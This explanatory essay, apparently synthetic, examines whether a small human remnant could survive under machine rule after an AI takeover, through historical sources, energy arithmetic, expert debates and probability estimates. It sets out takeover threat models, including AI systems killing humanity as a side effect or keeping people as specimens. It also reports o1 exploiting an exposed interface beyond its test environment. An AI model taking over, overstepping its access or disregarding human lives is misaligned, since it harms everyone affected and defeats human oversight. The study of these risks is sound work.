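# Could a small human population survive in a world run by machines?

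## What the scenario says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) could eventually lead to a world in which machines hold power and only a small human population survives. The survivors live because the machines keep them, tolerate them or overlook them. This outcome falls between human extinction and a future in which people stay in charge. Writers have described versions of it since the 1860s.

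Modern versions mostly start from superintelligence, an AI system or group of systems far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one as of October 2026, and specialists disagree about how soon anyone could and what would follow. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject, even if it is not hostile to anyone. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power over the world. Any survivors would live in a state of disempowerment, in which humans no longer decide how the world goes. People could also reach that state without a takeover, by handing over one decision after another until none of importance remained. Either way, the survivors would have a keeper, meaning the machine or group of machines that determines whether, where and how they live, even if it only leaves them alone.

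The full scenario joins four claims:

1. Machines come to hold power over the world.
2. Humans survive this.
3. The survivors are few.
4. The state lasts.

Each of these claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. Machines might take power and leave nobody alive. They might take power and leave eight billion people alive but disempowered, which is a quite different future. Or a remnant might survive for two generations and then die out, which would be a slow extinction.

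All four claims must be true together, so the scenario is less likely than any one of them. For illustration, if each claim had a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the scenario would have about a 6% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Some of the claims also make others less likely. A keeper that cares about people is a good reason to expect survivors, but it gives little reason to expect only a few of them. A keeper ruthless enough to remove 99.9% of humanity may well remove the rest.

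### How the survivors could come to be there

Stories and arguments about this future differ a good deal in how the humans got into it:

- The keeper holds some people captive for display, much as a zoo does, and they know it.
- It keeps them as pets, because it likes having individual humans around, and looks after them accordingly.
- It sets aside a reserve and lets the people inside run most of their own affairs, so long as they stay within the boundary.
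- It maintains a stock of humans for study, or as a backup in case it later needs something that only living humans can supply.
- Machines killed or displaced most of humanity and never got round to the stragglers, who live in places too remote to be worth clearing.
- Nobody killed anyone. People lived comfortably under machine rule, had too few children to replace themselves, and dwindled.

Captives, pets, reserves and stocks all require a keeper that wants humans for some purpose, and that purpose determines how many there are. Stragglers require only machines that are indifferent to whether humans live. This makes their survival more plausible at first, but it becomes less plausible later because a machine economy that keeps growing may eventually take over the remote places too. Low birth rates would explain why the dwindling people became few, but the same rates would keep shrinking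 their population, so that scenario also needs a reason for the decline to stop.

### What counts as small

A small surviving population here means anything from a few thousand people to about ten million, which is roughly a thousandth of today's population. Ten million is about the population of Portugal, enough to sustain universities and an opera house, while five thousand people would make a small town.

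What the evidence can show depends partly on how "extinction" and "catastrophe" are defined. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and experienced forecasters for the chances of various global disasters, and the specialists mostly gave higher ones. It ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the tournament defined "extinction" as a total human population below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than a tenth of the population within five years.

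Under those rules, humanity would count as extinct if only 4,000 people survived in a keeper's enclosure. A violent takeover that left two million people on a reserve would count as a catastrophe, as would a war that killed 11% of humanity and left everyone else free. If three centuries of falling births reduced the population to two million, that might count as neither, since no event killed anybody. The scenario could therefore fall into either of the tournament's categories or neither, so neither the extinction forecasts nor the catastrophe forecasts measure its probability.

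### From Butler's horses to Tegmark's zoo

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter signed "Cellarius" to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines* treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than animals or plants, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. Butler expected people to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought they would continue to exist and would probably be better off domesticated than wild.

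Butler argued that humans would survive because machines depend on them. Machines need people to build, fuel and repair them, and to recycle old machines into new ones. Humans look after livestock because they would suffer badly without the animals, and he thought machines would look after humans for the same reason. He allowed that this might change, since machinery already helped to make machinery and machines might one day reproduce on their own, though he judged that day remote. This argument fails once machines can build, fuel and repair themselves, and superintelligence as people now imagine it could presumably do all of that.

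The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine, though it is hard to tell how far Butler was joking. He added that if such a war was already impossible, human servitude had begun. When he reworked the passage for his novel *Erewhon*, he gave the comfortable view to people who "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". So the complaint that survival might be degrading even if people were well fed is nearly as old as the scenario.

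Marvin Minsky's much-quoted line, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," comes from a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970). The article reported on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and on the people then building AI. Minsky, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Darrach that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it.

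Darrach spoke to Minsky and printed the words as a direct quotation, so he is a first-hand source, but he was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, a timetable that other researchers he consulted thought somewhat wishful. The remark is best treated as Darrach's report of what Minsky said.

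Minsky made the remark about pets while discussing a computer in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defences that came to put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. A machine able to write its own programs could, without any malice, write one that cancelled its ethical instructions. He did not think people could simply pull the plug, because switching off a system that runs an entire economy "is like cutting off its food supply". Darrach also described how machines might gain control without seizing it, as fiscal planners, generals and diplomats each delegated more of their judgement for the sake of speed and efficiency. These passages are about how machines might come to hold power. On whether people would survive, Minsky said only that it would depend on luck, and he did not suggest that the machines would keep only a few people as pets.

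Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is also famous for an animal comparison, though he may never have made it in the form now quoted. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* has him looking forward to a time when humans are to robots what dogs are to humans, and adding that he is rooting for the machines. In the interview text, Liversidge (1987), *Profile of Claude Shannon*, these are two separate answers. Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him. He mentioned the dogs later, after saying he could easily imagine being friends with a robot, so the comparison describes humans as inferior companions rather than survivors of a conquest. Omni magazine ran the interview in a slightly different form, so its editors may have joined the two answers. Shannon told Liversidge that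 he did not know whether machines would replace people, and in a 1989 interview he doubted that they "would take over", according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the most detailed of the older versions in *The Age of Robots* (1993). If robots did nearly all the work, he argued, money would accumulate in the robot industries, and the people who used to earn wages could not buy what the robots made. He thought people would vote to tax those industries and pay themselves a pension, lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

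In this future, humans survive among far superior machines, but it doesn't fit two of the scenario's four claims. Everyone is retired, and humans formally remain in charge. Robots cannot vote. Corporate law is built into the robot companies' software, where it works much like a conscience, and law-abiding companies act together against any that break it. Anyone who wants to enhance themselves beyond broad human limits must give up their legal status as a human and leave Earth.

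In the scenario, robot companies put their research divisions in space, where taxes are low. If a parent company fails, its division carries on without customers or voters to answer to. Over time the division rewrites itself, and its built-in laws fade. In a 1995 Wired interview with Charles Platt, excerpted in Elon University's collection of old predictions, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that would turn all the local materials into machines and create a serious problem for the humans in pampered retirement on Earth. According to the university's summary of the interview, he predicted that machine intelligence would gently eliminate humans while remembering them kindly as its creator. In a 1998 book, Moravec again promised a long retirement, but according to a review, The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he also mused that robots might reduce humans to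 the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve.

Over about five years, Moravec described futures in which humans live on pensions, are protected, or have vanished. These futures need not conflict, since one could turn into the next. His pensioners are safe as long as human law binds every machine powerful enough to hurt them, and his account of space explains how that condition would end. This account is an early and fairly concrete reason to doubt that their safety would last.

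The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* sets out twelve futures, including one in which a small human population survives. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condenses the twelve for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. In "Zookeeper", an omnipotent AI "keeps some humans around", and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

Several other scenarios on the list differ from the zookeeper scenario by a single feature. The "Conquerors" see humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and get rid of them all. In "Descendants" AIs also replace humanity, but they give it a graceful exit, so that people regard them as worthy heirs. The "Protector God" has as much power as the zookeeper and uses it to make people happy, intervening so discreetly that many doubt it exists. It differs from the zookeeper largely in how the humans feel about their position,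 and perhaps in whether they know what that position is.

The word "some" is new in Conn's one-sentence version. Butler's domesticated humans, Minsky's pets, Shannon's dogs and Moravec's pensioners could all have numbered in the billions. Conn doesn't say why the zookeeper would keep people, how many it would keep or for how long, so the idea of a small population entered the tradition as an unsupported assumption.

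### Survival that may still be a catastrophe

Under the main classifications of existential risk, this scenario can still count as an existential catastrophe even though people survive. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers and rejects a definition limited to human extinction. In her account, human extinction is so grave partly because only humans have any remotely realistic prospect of settling parts of the universe beyond the Earth. Ten million people on a reserve have presumably lost that prospect, unless the keeper chooses to give it back.

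The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition has the same two parts. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, it defines existential risks as those that threaten either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for desirable development. The machines would count as such life. Bostrom also sorted the risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation short of technological maturity (roughly, having nearly all the technology that nature allows), a flawed realisation of that maturity, and ruin after a good start. If only the humans count, a remnant kept by the machines looks like permanent stagnation. If the machines count as humanity's heirs, civilisation does reach maturity, though perhaps in a flawed form. Whether it is flawed depends on what the machines' own existence is worth, which the size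 of the human population does not settle.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value). A few thousand survivors living by hunting and fishing, with no machines nearby, would resemble a collapse, but dystopia seems the better fit if a machine civilisation is flourishing elsewhere. Ord also distinguishes dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. This covers both miserable captives in a zoo run by machines and a contented population kept as pets, although the lives of the contented humans would still depend on what the machines chose to do.

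All of these definitions depend on permanence. If the keeper held a million people for a thousand years and then let them go, with room to grow and a say in what happened next, the episode might be among the worst in history without being an existential catastrophe. The scenario's claim that the state lasts makes survival more than a postponement of extinction, but it could also make that survival an existential catastrophe.

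## What it would cost machines to spare humans

Whether anyone survives a takeover depends on how many resources the machines would have to give up to spare humans, and on whether they would care enough to do it. The amount depends mostly on physics and is very small. Most of the disagreement is about whether the machines would care enough.

### Why indifference could be enough to kill everyone

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he expects a superintelligence indifferent to human life to kill everyone as a side effect of its other projects. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere (everything alive on Earth's surface) yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. With that extra energy,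 a machine could design and launch its space probes slightly sooner, and so reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

Soares argues that a machine would harvest the biosphere as long as that yielded more energy than it took, even though the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy than Earth's forests do. It would harvest the Sun too, which would be enough to kill humans, because Earth would freeze once a Dyson swarm (a mass of solar collectors orbiting a star) blocked its sunlight. He also argues that the machine would have a security motive for killing people, since those who had built one superintelligence might build a second. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

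The energy in the biosphere is the weakest part of this argument. Even if Soares's figure held for every square metre of the globe, burning the whole biosphere would yield what the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second (own arithmetic). That energy would matter more to machines that had not yet built a Dyson swarm, since it could run today's world economy for over two centuries. The security motive also weakens as the machines get stronger. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in the comments that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with the energy in that person's food.

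*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, responds to the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight merely because the share is so small, just as Arnault doesn't send a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. People couldn't count on trading for the sunlight either, since a superintelligence could probably make more of what it wanted by using the light itself.

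Several readers in the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's post thought Arnault was a bad example. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so anyone who predicted he would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. A defender of the post replied that even a generous billionaire gives for his own purposes and not to whoever asks.

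Yudkowsky's point is narrower than these replies assume, and it seems correct. Being rich doesn't give someone a reason to spend money on a goal he doesn't have. But this doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would have the goal of sparing humans. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, "if Something wanted to do that to us".

Yudkowsky's argument also needs at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight rather than just a few gigawatts. He thinks commercial training pushes in that direction because companies reward persistence on hard problems. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. The program that o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to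 print the answer.

That is good evidence that a system will persist at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that its wants would have no limit. For the second claim, Yudkowsky relies on theory. He argues that a lazy machine might find it easiest to build an energetic successor, and that a system with a hundred different wants probably has at least one that a little more energy would always help satisfy. And an AI that ran off to the woods with a small solar panel would not change the outcome, because its developer would count it as a failure and build another.

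### The energy bill

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The shares below are own arithmetic from standard astronomical values.

| What the machines would give up | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| The energy that 8 billion bodies burn, at 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A moving gap in a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
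| A permanently open band in the same swarm | 7 × 10⁻³ |

The gap costs much more than the light that reaches Earth, because the Sun is a disc and not a point. Light travels to Earth from the whole disc, and the gap must be wide enough to let all of it through. Suppose the collectors sit at Mercury's average distance from the Sun, r = 58 million km, while Earth is at d = 150 million km. The beam that joins the Sun (radius S = 696,000 km) to Earth (radius E = 6,400 km) narrows steadily along the way. Where it crosses the swarm, its radius is

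ρ = S(1 − r/d) + E(r/d) ≈ 430,000 km

A round hole of that radius takes up ρ²/4r² of the sphere, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If the Sun were a point, the hole would take up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 30,000 times less. The hole also has to follow Earth around its orbit. Leaving open the whole band it traces over a year would avoid this, but would take up ρ/r of the sphere, about 0.7%.

The moving gap looks like the more natural design. Any collector in free orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per orbit, so a band doesn't stay empty by itself, but each collector could turn edge-on as it passed in front of Earth. The machines could reduce the loss of light further by placing more collectors farther out, to catch the light that came through the gap and missed Earth. They could also close the gap and light Earth with lamps. Sparing Earth's daylight would therefore take between a hundred-thousandth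 and a billionth of one star's output, depending on how much engineering the machines did. That is still a very small share, though larger than Yudkowsky's $77 (as a share of Arnault's fortune, the moving gap comes to about $2.3 million).

### Heat and delay

But protecting the climate may be a bigger sacrifice for machines than leaving humans enough sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, thinks that rapid industrialisation would wreck Earth's climate, and that this matters much more than a Dyson swarm.

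Rough numbers support him. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it to space, which it does faster when it is hotter. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. If machines on the ground used 600 times today's energy, a little over nine doublings, Earth would have to radiate a tenth more heat, and its surface would warm by about 7°C before counting any feedbacks. Four more doublings would push the average surface temperature above 90°C (own arithmetic again). An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that temperature in about 13 years, quite possibly before it had finished a Dyson swarm.

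The machines could avoid this by moving their industry into space early, or by building sealed shelters for people before the heat became lethal. Either would slow them down. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay them by closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that keeping people alive would delay them by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

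For a patient machine, the largest loss from sparing humans would be a month's delay in spreading into space. Cosmic expansion removes about two parts in ten billion of the reachable universe every year. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, so a year's delay would lose roughly one of them. A galaxy has around a hundred billion stars, and leaving humanity the entire Sun forever would give up one. On these figures, a month's delay would lose billions of times more than giving up the Sun would, but still only about one part in sixty billion of everything within reach.

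The order reverses for a machine that cares mainly about the near future or the solar system. Losing a month in the middle of an industrial boom or leaving a gap in the swarm could be a large loss for such a machine.

Greenblatt describes three ways machines could spare people. Preserving Earth as a living planet would take the most resources, though he still estimates less than a billionth of what the machines would have in the long run. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boils the oceans would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. So a machine that aimed only to keep humans alive, using as few resources as possible, might well save them and still destroy the world they lived in.

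### Would a little concern be enough?

Christiano's main reply to Soares starts from how little an AI would gain by killing humans, which he guesses is between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh a gain that small. Soares had described what would happen if an AI were completely indifferent to whether people live, but Christiano thinks the real question is how likely that indifference is.

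Christiano thinks an AI would probably care enough about humans to use a trillionth of its resources to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on not killing strangers they mostly don't care about, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that minds produced by a messy process tend to have messy preferences, and that an AI that had dealt with the civilisation that made it could come to care slightly about it in many ways. He could see the chance of some concern falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

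He still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might grab resources from humans because being a few days faster could decide who won. Weak AIs might kill people because they had no safer way to control them. Some AIs might have plans for Earth in particular, or dislike humans.

Soares conceded in his answer that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he expects it to satisfy that concern by making something it prefers to the humans who already exist. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature. Given enough power, they might also end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their own taste, leaving a facsimile of nature. An AI that treated humanity this way would leave a facsimile of humanity, which Soares doesn't count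 as survival. He added that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo". He had thought little about which of these was more likely, because to him they all meant losing nearly everything worth having.

The facsimile worry is strongest if the machine cares about humans as a type, since a type can always have a better example, and weaker if it cares about the particular people who already exist. Another commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture might well pick up a habit of respecting other beings' boundaries. A machine with that habit would not set out to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone, as it would an equivalent society of octopuses.

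A separate objection is that an agent with slight concern for humans might not give them even a slight share of its resources. Someone who likes tea almost as much as coffee may still order coffee every time. Similarly, a machine might mildly prefer a universe with humans in it but prefer an extra galaxy even more. A billionth of the reachable universe is about four galaxies, which is a lot to give up for a mild preference. Christiano's argument therefore requires machines to have the kind of concern that makes them willing to give up a small *fraction* of what they have, however much that turns out to be. People do seem to have some concern of this kind. Few would kill a village to become a billionth richer, even if they were so rich that a billionth could buy a city. It is uncertain whether AIs would have it, so the smallness of the fraction doesn't establish that they would spare humans.

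Even an AI that cares about humans in the right way might be too late to save them. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival. A dollar is plenty while Earth is intact, because air and food are readily available. Once other machines have begun to take the planet apart, a dollar is no longer enough, because a breathable atmosphere has become expensive to provide.

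A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* suggests that patient, competing AIs might do best to secure resources first and act on their particular values only in the far future, once they could make firm agreements with one another. By then, humans might no longer exist. The discussion opens by calling the exchange between Soares, Christiano and Yudkowsky "unresolved", which still seems fair.

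### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate probabilities, all conditional on a takeover. He calls the result low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but the steps in his estimate show where people disagree.

His definitions affect the numbers. He doesn't count AIs gaining power as a takeover if they do so through deals with humans that they largely keep. He counts people as dead if they are changed so drastically without their informed consent that they become very different people. He also counts people scanned into software as dead, but only if they would object on reflection. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. If four thousand people survived in an enclosure, humanity would not be extinct by his definition, but it would be under the rules of the forecasting tournament described earlier.

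He then reasons as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because some other powerful party would reward them for it.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small motive fails anyway. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay is a serious loss, they might be locked in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to slow, or they might never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).
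3. There is a 30% chance of a much larger motive, above a thousandth of what the AIs care about, which would probably overcome those obstacles. He lowers the 20% to 15% to allow for it.
4. The AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all, which helps a little more. He ends with a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, and this includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
5. The AIs might actively want to kill people or remake them, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.
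6. The takeover itself might be violent. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

The three routes to extinction add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35 = 0.26). This brings total expected deaths to about 50% of people.

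That 50% is an average over very different outcomes, which could include futures where almost everyone lives and futures where almost everyone dies. It doesn't mean that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity. Some steps are also judgements with no calculation behind them, such as the split in step 4 between killing many people and killing everyone.

The estimate in step 1 matters most. One reader of the notes accepted much of the reasoning but couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. Most of that came from the possibility that aliens would trade for human survival, and only about 1% from concern produced by training. Getting an AI to care about people themselves, and to keep caring as it became far more intelligent, would require a great deal to go right, and developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing 85% with 10–15% in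 step 1 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to around 10%. Extinction then becomes by far the most likely result, since Greenblatt agrees that all-powerful AIs with no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone.

The reader has a point, because a takeover would itself be evidence that training had gone badly wrong. But the reader assumes that training either succeeds or instills no concern for people at all. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and reward them for being considerate. This could produce a system with aims bad enough to make it seize power but still some weak concern for people. Nobody has observed what happens to such concern in a superintelligence, so 1% looks overconfident, and 85% may be too.

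Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic than Greenblatt. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats survival as a niche scenario and calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. The page also says that the book's title doesn't claim complete certainty, and compares it to shouting a warning at a friend who is about to drink poison.

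### Why low cost doesn't mean few survivors

Greenblatt's earlier odds, posted under Soares's article, are a better guide to how many people would survive than his headline figures. He gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that an AI which did so would kill everyone. Together these imply about a one-in-six chance that a takeover would leave some survivors, but no more than 80 million. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%, which would reduce that chance to around 7% if the two-thirds estimate still held. The chance of leaving fewer than ten million survivors would be lower still, perhaps a few percent. These odds are rough guesses, and he has changed them more than once.

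Energy needs give no reason to expect the surviving population to be small. A trillionth of the Sun's output, or 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, would support about 38 billion people at 10 kilowatts each, roughly what an average American uses for all purposes. Growing all their food under lamps would take more energy, because crops turn only a percent or two of the light they receive into food. But even at 50 kilowatts each, the same power would support 7.7 billion people, nearly everyone alive today.

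A keeper willing to support ten million people would save almost no energy by refusing to support the rest. At 10 kilowatts each, the other eight billion or so would use about two ten-trillionths of one star's output. So if only a few humans survive, there must be a reason other than the energy needed to support more. Perhaps the machines killed most people during the takeover, before they were secure enough to be generous, or the keeper has some purpose that needs only a few humans.

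Shelter is the one human need that might limit how many people the machines spared. Building sealed habitats for eight billion people within a few months would be a huge task for a machine economy in its first years, and building them for ten million would be about 800 times easier. Machines that were in a hurry and cared only slightly about humans might therefore save as many people as they conveniently could and let the rest die. The shortage of shelter would be temporary, so the machines could let the population grow again later if they wanted to.

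### Disempowerment as the baseline

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if sparing people takes so few resources, the most likely future may be one in which machines take nearly everything and humanity lives comfortably on what is left. According to the essay, fully developed superintelligences would have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to make people miserable by exploiting them. Once they had decided to let humanity exist, they could easily make its life good, because applying their technical skill would take no extra resources. The lasting restriction would be on matter and energy, as humans would get only a tiny share of the reachable universe and have no prospect of growing to rival the machines.

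The essay explicitly assumes that the AIs would be at least slightly aligned with human interests, enough that they wouldn't let humanity go extinct when preventing it would take very little of their resources. Training on human writing might make them that aligned, and they could go on sparing humans indefinitely if they kept their values from drifting. The essay presents this effect of training as plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Anyone who gives the premise a 10% chance of being true will not see disempowerment as the baseline outcome.

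The energy figures suggest that humans could survive without real power under machines that value them to very different degrees. A machine that would devote a billionth of its resources to people could keep them alive, and one that would devote a thousandth still wouldn't be sharing much power, although it would care a million times more. One commenter saw a much narrower range and called the outcome a "very fragile equilibrium", in which humans would die out if the machines valued them a little less and would share real power if the machines valued them a little more. The arrangement looks more fragile in the early years, when the machines' infrastructure is getting in the way of human life and the machines would have to accept the whole delay at once.

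The essay's conclusion might mean little for anyone now alive. In another exchange under the essay, its author concedes that a really stingy superintelligence could skip even the scanning of brains, let everyone die, and rebuild humanity at a more convenient time from genetic data and internet archives. This would be an extinction by Greenblatt's definitions, but in the essay's terms the "future of humanity" would have survived, since the phrase covers whatever minds eventually descend from human civilisation, whether or not they are biological humans.

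The essay therefore supports only part of the scenario of a small human population. It gives a reason to expect that humans would survive and that their loss of power would be permanent, but no reason to expect few humans, since even a small fraction of one star's light could support billions.

### Survivors by accident

Some humans might also survive even if the machines didn't care about them, because killing every last human is hard. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the forecasting tournament who called this perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and many of them could survive a nuclear or biological attack. A machine might then leave them alone, since they would pose no threat unless they started to rebuild an industrial civilisation.

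That account is reasonable for the first few years after a takeover, but the article argues that it fails later, because a takeover differs from a war or a plague. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius, and a pandemic eventually reaches people who are immune. A machine economy that keeps growing is limited only by the matter and energy in the solar system. It might cover the land with factories and data centres, overheat the planet, take the Sun's light, or dismantle Earth for materials. Any of these would affect Arctic villages as well as cities.

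How long the remaining humans could survive would depend mostly on how fast the machines' industry grew. If its energy use on Earth started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, the planet would be about 7°C hotter in a little over nine years. If it doubled every ten years, the same warming would take about 92 years, long enough for three or four generations to grow up in remote places. Another four doublings, or forty years at that slower rate, would make the surface too hot to live on. Humans could last much longer if the machines moved their industry off Earth early or stopped expanding it. But machines that kept expanding in space might still surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, and if they were indifferent to humans, they would have no reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

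## Reasons machines might have to keep a few humans

A machine that doesn't care about people might still keep some of them alive to use on Earth, to trade to somebody else, or in case someone is testing it. A small number of people may be enough for any of these purposes.

### Specimens

Some people have written open letters to future superintelligences, giving reasons to preserve humanity. One common reason is that extinction is irreversible. A machine that destroyed humanity and later found a use for it would have to recreate it, which might take more resources than preserving it would have.

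A reply to one such letter, written as advice to the machine, agrees that keeping humans would preserve the machine's options but argues that a few thousand in a space habitat would be enough. It compares this to conserving three-toed sloths, which would take only a few thousand animals. The captive humans would also be safer to keep than billions of free people on Earth, who could build a rival AI. If the captives rebelled, the machine could shut off their air or release a sedative.

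A few thousand people would be enough for some kinds of study but far too few for others. Machines interested in human bodies might learn nearly everything from several hundred people. They would need whole societies to study how languages split or how states form, preferably several with no contact between them, and so perhaps millions of people. They could have a practical reason to do this, because humanity would be their only example of a species that evolved intelligence and then built thinking machines, and they might expect to meet others.

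Machines might keep some humans to study, but the more they already knew about people, the fewer living ones they would need. Genomes, brain scans and written records would take up almost no room and could never rebel. Machines that could simulate people accurately could also rerun history under many different conditions, which would be impossible with humans on a reserve. Living humans would remain useful for study only if scans missed something important, and even then the machines might eventually finish studying them.

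### Spare workers

*Living with AGI* suggests a different use for humans, as a backup in case the machines fail. A severe solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse might disable electronics over a wide area, but people could still work afterwards. The essay favours a small population because a keeper could condition its behaviour closely and predict it. It concedes that a ruthless optimiser might not tolerate even a tiny risk of revolt.

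The number of people machines would need to keep for repairs depends on the damage. A few thousand caretakers could replace burnt-out parts and switch on spare machines from a shielded store, but robots in the same store could do that too. People would be much harder to replace if industry had to be rebuilt from ruins. Rebuilding would take miners, chemists, chip makers and everyone who feeds and teaches them, probably many millions of people. A population with those skills could also build a new AI.

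Humans kept as a backup workforce would have to be independent enough to survive whatever had stopped the machines. People in a space habitat would be no help if the same failure stopped their air pumps. The workers would also need to improvise, and strict conditioning might destroy that ability. A smaller, more tightly managed population would have fewer abilities that a well-designed robot lacked. That makes a small human backup hard to justify, unless the machines keeping it distrust every other machine they could build.

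### Trading humans to aliens

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares describes how a machine with no interest in people could still gain from preserving their minds. Before or while killing everyone, it might scan human brains and store the scans in case it later met advanced aliens willing to trade for them. Kind aliens could then run the minds and give them a little territory to live in. Soares adds that this outcome would depend on the aliens' compassion, and that they may well not be nice.

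The machine might have to wait a very long time for a buyer. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) puts the nearest expanding aliens at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. Two civilisations that far apart, expanding towards each other at almost the speed of light, would meet after about 50 million years (own arithmetic). A living human population would have to last for some two million generations before anyone could buy it, while scans would need only reliable storage.

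The number of minds worth storing would depend on the buyer. A collector might want one good scan, which it could copy as often as it liked. A buyer who felt pity would pay for everyone it could rescue, so a machine that expected such buyers should scan as many people as possible. Either way, no one would be alive in the meantime unless buyers paid extra for a human society that had never died out.

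A machine might also keep humans alive as evidence that it could tolerate weaker neighbours. If it expected to meet stronger civilisations, it could worry that they would punish a machine that had destroyed its makers, or refuse to deal with it. Aliens who still controlled their own AI would have a particular reason to object to such a machine.

This evidence may be weak, though. Giving up a billionth of one's resources shows very little restraint, and a machine could fake even that by recreating some contented humans shortly before visitors arrived. Machines that could inspect each other's code would learn more from that than from touring a reserve. The visitors might also care very little about humans.

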